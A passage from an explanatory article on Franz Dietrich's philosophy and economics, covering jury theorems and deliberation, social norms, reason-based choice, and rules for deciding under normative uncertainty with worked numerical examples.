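Their simulations suggest that discussion is much better at making up for unequally informed voters than at preventing overcounting. It also reliably helps people combine arguments that belong together. They recommend discussions in which people share a lot and no kind of evidence has an advantage, but people need not participate equally.

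The model takes the probabilities of sharing and absorbing as given, so it does not explain why people withhold what they know. It also leaves out how a group organises its discussion, which may matter too. In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) attribute the wisdom of deliberating groups to the way members break problems into parts together.

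### What this means for democracy

The theorems support letting many people decide instead of a few only if the many are as competent as the few, so they don't show that an electorate beats a panel of experts. In the example above, a single expert who is right on 85% of questions would do better than a majority of any size. In the new theorem, the share of easy questions limits how reliable a majority can be, whereas in Condorcet's theorem any competence above one half is enough in a large group. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education can matter as much as group size.

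They also assume that people vote for what they believe. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that this can be irrational even for voters who all want the correct answer. A vote makes a difference only if the others are evenly split, and that split is evidence that may outweigh the voter's private information. Dietrich replies that such models usually assume voters have no wish to be sincere and attribute all their disagreements to private information. He and Spiekermann add that one vote is so unlikely to be decisive that even a slight preference for sincerity makes honest voting rational. This argument is convincing for a national referendum but less so for a committee of three, where one vote is often decisive.

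Other defences of democracy do not depend on correct answers. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann acknowledge that the theorems belong to a view that judges democracy by its outcomes and not purely by its procedures. A jury theorem adds nothing to the case for a fair vote if no option is correct independently of that vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* also describes a search for theorems that contradict Condorcet's, including some in which a limited and possibly small group is best.

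### Social norms

Dietrich and Spiekermann have since turned from how communication affects beliefs to how it creates obligations. In *What are social norms?* (2026), they argue that a social norm, such as standing on the right on London Underground escalators, exists because enough members of a group have communicated to enough others that they want the behaviour to be obligatory. They can do this by saying so, by nodding or by tutting at someone who stands on the left.

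Most recent accounts say that norms consist in, or depend on, people's attitudes, such as what they expect of one another, sometimes together with what they do. Dietrich and Spiekermann challenge this by imagining a group whose members all dream, independently, that the others expect a certain behaviour. When they wake, they all believe the dream, form the same expectation themselves and act on it. The group now has the attitudes and the behaviour, but nobody has communicated anything, and Dietrich and Spiekermann think there is only the illusion of a norm. Someone who thinks shared expectations are enough for a norm could disagree.

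They also compare norms with contracts. A contract binds even people who signed it with secret reservations, and a norm can similarly arise from support that people only pretend to feel, if they pretend consistently enough. They point out that, unlike a contract, which typically needs no renewal, a norm disappears if people stop expressing support for it. If the regulars at a pub's weekly darts evening stop criticising absentees, attendance is eventually no longer required.

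A norm can exist without giving anyone a reason to obey it. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest that a norm may give people a reason if the group adopted it autonomously, if members justified it with reasons that others could accept, or if everyone consented. They leave open which of these is right. In each case, people must be able to comply, and the norm must concern only the group and those who deal with it. If residents of the United Kingdom adopted a norm about the cutlery people use in Vietnam, the norm would exist, but people in Vietnam would have no obligation to follow it.

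## How does he model a person's reasons and uncertainty about values?

Dietrich models a person's reasons as the properties of options that matter to that person, and uncertainty about values as probabilities for rival standards of value. Economists' usual theory of rational choice largely leaves out both. It takes an agent's preferences over outcomes as given and is used to determine which actions serve them. In this theory, new information can change what the agent expects an action to lead to, but not which outcomes the agent prefers. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, wanted to explain where those preferences come from and how thinking about reasons could change them.

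In their theory, an agent has a set of motivating reasons, which are propositions that can affect the agent's preferences, and a single ranking of combinations of reasons. The agent prefers x to y when the motivating reasons that hold of x rank above those that hold of y. Suppose someone is choosing between a cheap flat and an expensive one near a park. If only price matters to them, they prefer the cheap flat. If they have a child and parks start to matter too, they may prefer the expensive one. Their set of motivating reasons has changed, but their information about the flats and their ranking, which already placed "near a park" above "cheap", have stayed the same.

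Two axioms lead to such a ranking. If the same motivating reasons hold of two alternatives, the agent is indifferent between them. And if a further reason becomes motivating but holds of neither alternative, the agent's preference between them stays the same.

### How a chocolate-covered pear changes a choice

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, applied the idea to choices that seem inconsistent. In one example, a dinner guest called William is offered a basket with two small apples and one big banana. He likes big fruit, but thinks it impolite to take the last fruit of its kind, and he ranks any polite choice above any impolite one. He therefore takes an apple. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, its smell makes William forget about politeness, so he considers only size and takes the banana.

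| Fruit | What William sees without the pear | What William sees with the pear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each small apple | small, polite | small |
| Big banana | big | big |
| Small pear | (not in the basket) | small |
| Choice | an apple | the banana |

No fixed ranking of the fruits produces both of William's choices. If he ranked an apple above the banana, the presence of a pear he doesn't take could not move the banana to the top. Dietrich and List explain both choices with one ranking of property bundles, in which "small, polite" is above "big" and "big" is above "small". The context changes which properties William notices.

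Another guest, Pauline, always cares about being polite. She also takes an apple from the first basket. But if the host removes one apple, the remaining apple and the banana are each the last of their kind, so neither choice is polite and she takes the bigger fruit. Her choices break the classical rules just as William's do, but she still cares about the same things, and only the politeness of taking the apple has changed. Dietrich and List associate shifts like William's with bounded rationality, including the effects of how someone describes the options, and they regard choices like Pauline's as sophisticated.

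With enough properties, one could explain almost any behaviour this way. Dietrich and List therefore require the modeller to list the candidate properties in advance and to assume a change of motivation only where the contexts differ in some listed property. Even then, choices alone may not reveal a person's reasons. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who picks coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model based only on cup colour predicts the same choice. Swapping the cups would distinguish the two explanations, but nobody can run every such test.

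### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List made a similar point about ethics in *What Matters and How It Matters* (*Philosophical Review*, 2017). They represent a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in each context and how bundles of those properties rank against one another. Together these determine which options are permissible. They classify a theory as relativist if the relevant properties vary with the context and universalist if they don't.

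Two moral theories can permit exactly the same acts for different reasons. Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content (what a theory permits and forbids). Suppose one theory holds that lying is wrong in itself and another holds that betraying trust is wrong. If every possible lie would betray trust, and nothing else would, the theories would give the same verdict in every case but disagree about why lying is wrong. Dietrich and List's 2017 representation records this disagreement, which a list of permitted acts would omit.

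Dietrich, Antonios Staras and Robert Sugden study reasoning that can lead, for instance, from a belief and an intention to a further intention. In one paper, they examine how the statistician Leonard Savage reasoned his way back to consistency after his first answers to a famous choice problem broke his own axioms. They defend that reasoning against a philosophical objection, but deny that it entitles behavioural scientists to correct other people's choices.

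### Brian Jabarian and a second kind of uncertainty

People often do not know what they should care about. Dietrich has worked on this problem mainly with Brian Jabarian, whose philosophy thesis at Paris 1 Dietrich directed jointly with the moral philosopher Laurent Jaffro. *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (Jabarian 2023) develops a framework for individual decisions and then uses surveys to establish that people are uncertain about values. The first part led to three joint papers with Dietrich, and the second led to a fourth, written with Dietrich and the economist Marc Fleurbaey. When he defended the thesis in September 2023, Jabarian was the Howard and Nancy Marks Principal Researcher at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business.

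In *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian illustrate normative uncertainty with a public health institution that is considering a vaccine. The institution may not know whether the vaccine would make the population better off, which is an empirical uncertainty that trials can reduce. But even if it knew every fact about the vaccine, it could still wonder whether to require vaccination against the will of many citizens. This uncertainty is normative because it concerns how much weight freedom should have against well-being, which trials can't settle.

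Dietrich and Jabarian argue that the standard model breaks if uncertainty about values is treated as a special case of uncertainty about facts, by adding "freedom outweighs well-being" to the list of unknown facts. The model separates beliefs about the world from the values of consequences. If a state of the world also contained the truth about value, it would fix the values of the consequences, and the two would no longer be independent.

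### Expected value of what?

The best-known proposal for choosing under uncertainty about values is Expectationalism, the principle that one should choose the option with the highest expected value. In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) show that this principle is ambiguous. Their model has a finite set of valuations, each of which assigns a number to every option. The agent gives each valuation v a probability Pr(v) of being correct. An option a is a lottery that leads to outcome x with probability a(x), and v(x) is the value, according to v, of getting x for certain.

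Philosophers had usually averaged the values that the valuations assign to the option itself, risk included. Dietrich and Jabarian call this Standard Expectationalism:

Standard(a) = Σ Pr(v) · v(a), summed over valuations v

Ex-Post Expectationalism averages the values of final outcomes:

Ex-Post(a) = Σ a(x) · Pr(v) · v(x), summed over all pairs of an outcome x and a valuation v

Ex-Ante Expectationalism takes an extra step. One first works out the option's value prospect pₐ, which gives the probability of ending up with each level of value when both the outcome and the correct valuation are unknown. One then asks how good each valuation makes that prospect, and averages the answers:

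Ex-Ante(a) = Σ Pr(v) · v(pₐ), summed over valuations v

v(pₐ) is the value that v assigns to an option that, if v were certainly correct, would offer the same chances of the same values as pₐ.

Suppose a gamble pays 0 or 100 with equal chance, and two equally credible valuations assign these outcomes values of 0 and 100. The first valuation is risk-averse and values the gamble at 40, while the second is risk-neutral and values it at 50. Both value an alternative with a certain outcome at 47. Standard Expectationalism values the gamble at (40 + 50)/2 = 45, so the agent should take the certain alternative. Ex-Ante Expectationalism also gives 45, because the only uncertainty about value comes from the gamble itself. Ex-Post Expectationalism gives 50, because it averages only the values 0 and 100 and ignores the first valuation's risk aversion, so the agent should gamble.

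The standard and ex-ante rules differ on a policy with a certain outcome that is worth 100 on the first valuation and 0 on the second. Its standard value is 50. But its value prospect is an equal chance of 0 and 100, the same as the gamble's, so its ex-ante value is 45. The table also includes what Dietrich and Jabarian call Reverse Expectationalism, which applies the valuations to the uncertainty about value that remains once the outcome is known.

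| Rule | Gamble | Disputed policy | Safe alternative | Which risk can lower the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 45 | 50 | 47 | risk about facts |
| Ex-Post | 50 | 50 | 47 | neither |
| Ex-Ante | 45 | 45 | 47 | both |
| Reverse | 50 | 45 | 47 | risk about values |

An agent who follows the standard rule refuses a gamble on facts but accepts one of the same size on ethics. These four rules are the most natural ones, but Dietrich and Jabarian also define a rule for every way of dividing the possible combinations of outcome and correct valuation into groups. For each group, the agent evaluates the option as if they had learned that the true combination was in that group. The agent then averages these evaluations across the groups.

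### When the rules agree

All these rules coincide exactly when the agent is certain that the correct valuation is of von Neumann–Morgenstern type, meaning that the value of a lottery is always the average value of its outcomes:

v(a) = Σ a(x) · v(x), summed over outcomes x

If every credible valuation has this form, averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once. If some credible valuation doesn't, there is always an option to which two rules give different values. The proof compares two rules that treat all other valuations alike, but one applies this valuation to the whole lottery and the other applies it to the separate outcomes. Their results differ by the valuation's probability times the gap between the two sides of the equation. For the gamble, this is ½ × (40 − 50) = −5, the difference between 45 and 50.

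Many economists build this property into their models, and some philosophers think that value must have it. Dietrich and Jabarian think it is a coincidence when the property holds, but their case for allowing other valuations doesn't depend on that view. They argue that a theory of normative uncertainty should advise people based on the moral beliefs they actually have, and hardly anyone is completely certain that value has this property.

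The property also matters in an older debate. The economist John Harsanyi asked how someone should choose between social arrangements without knowing whose life they would lead, a problem with the same mathematical form as choosing without knowing which valuation is correct. He proposed averaging people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are constructed from their preferences between lotteries. The philosopher John Rawls preferred to make the worst position as good as possible. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure how well off anyone is, and Dietrich and Jabarian agree. In *Welfare vs. Utility* (2026), Dietrich uses comparative evidence, such as people's choices, to derive a different measure of welfare. With this measure, a theorem that Harsanyi used to support utilitarianism instead supports giving priority to the worse off.

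### From a recommendation to an open question

In *Decision Under Normative uncertainty*, the first version of their joint paper, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) conditionally defended an "impartial value theory", so called because its attitude to both kinds of risk comes from the valuations the agent finds credible. In slides for a Paris workshop that November, also titled *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian 2018), they called the theory "our favourite" and gave it the formula they later named Ex-Ante Expectationalism.

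They argued that someone who is certain that caution is correct should be cautious about ethics too. The standard rule overrides that belief where values are uncertain. They also explained that the impartial rule takes a plain average at the end because each valuation's figure already includes a deduction for all the risk, and a further deduction would count it twice.

By the next version, *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich 2019), impartiality had become "a natural default", and the aim was to set out the possible rules without defending one. The final version, published online in October 2021 and in the November 2022 issue of *Economics and Philosophy*, leaves the defence of impartiality to a separate paper on risk attitudes. It suggests that choosing between the rules may be as hard as deciding whether equality should apply to people's chances or their results.

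The retreat seems justified. A valuation that penalises gambles with people's health doesn't obviously support the same caution when the gamble is about which ethical theory is true. It is also unclear what impartiality requires when credible valuations disagree about risk, as in the example above, and the published paper leaves this case aside.

The ex-ante rule also assumes that a valuation must rank two options equally if they offer the same chances of the same values according to that valuation. Some egalitarians would reject this. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it, Ann and Ben, then giving it to Ann and tossing a coin are both certain to lead to an outcome of the same value. Many people still think the coin toss is fairer. Accommodating their view would require counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome, which the model permits because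 outcomes may include the context of a choice.

### Can one compare values across moral theories?

All these rules add up numbers from different valuations, which makes sense only if the numbers are on a common scale. Dietrich and Jabarian call this assumption "strong and debatable" and do not defend it.

A version of the vaccination case shows how the choice of scale can change the result. Suppose an institution gives 60% credence to a utilitarian valuation, on which a mandate is worth 1 and no mandate 0, and 40% to a rights-based one, on which a mandate is worth 0 and no mandate 2. The standard rule gives the mandate 0.6 and no mandate 0.8. Halving the rights-based values lowers no mandate to 0.4, so the mandate wins. Neither theory includes a rate for converting between welfare and rights that would determine which scale is right.

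Nicolas Côté goes further in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2023), which cites Dietrich and Jabarian. He argues that even on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, the expected moral value of an act is undefined, and that any general method for deciding under moral uncertainty must sometimes give pathological results. Dietrich and Jabarian's formulas have definite values only because they start from a finite set of valuations whose numbers can be added. If Côté is right, that starting point does not describe moral uncertainty in general.

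In reply, Dietrich and Jabarian point out that the standard rule requires a common unit but not a common zero. Adding 10 to both numbers on the rights-based scale would raise each option's overall value by 4 and leave their order unchanged. The ex-ante rule generally needs a common zero as well, because it pools values from different valuations into one prospect. They add that comparisons are easier between similar theories, such as egalitarian theories that differ only in how much inequality matters. This applies to many practical disagreements, but not to the one between welfare and rights.

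Another reply is to avoid comparing theories at all. Carr (2020), in *Normative uncertainty without theories*, proposes that an agent can be uncertain how much value an act has, whatever value turns out to be, without first assigning numbers to each theory and matching the scales. For theories that only rank options, the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested treating each theory as a voter, weighted by its credibility, and applying the Borda count. In the vaccination case the mandate would then win, because the utilitarian theory has more weight. This method needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake according to each theory, and the order of two options can depend on which others are available.

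In 2023, Sietze Kai Kuilman and colleagues, who also cite Dietrich and Jabarian, used Borda voting to study which ethical principles automated systems should follow when people disagree. Their data came from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They found that the method worked well on average, but that its results depended heavily on how the principles were formulated. Dietrich and Jabarian's own paper discusses people's decisions and does not mention machines.
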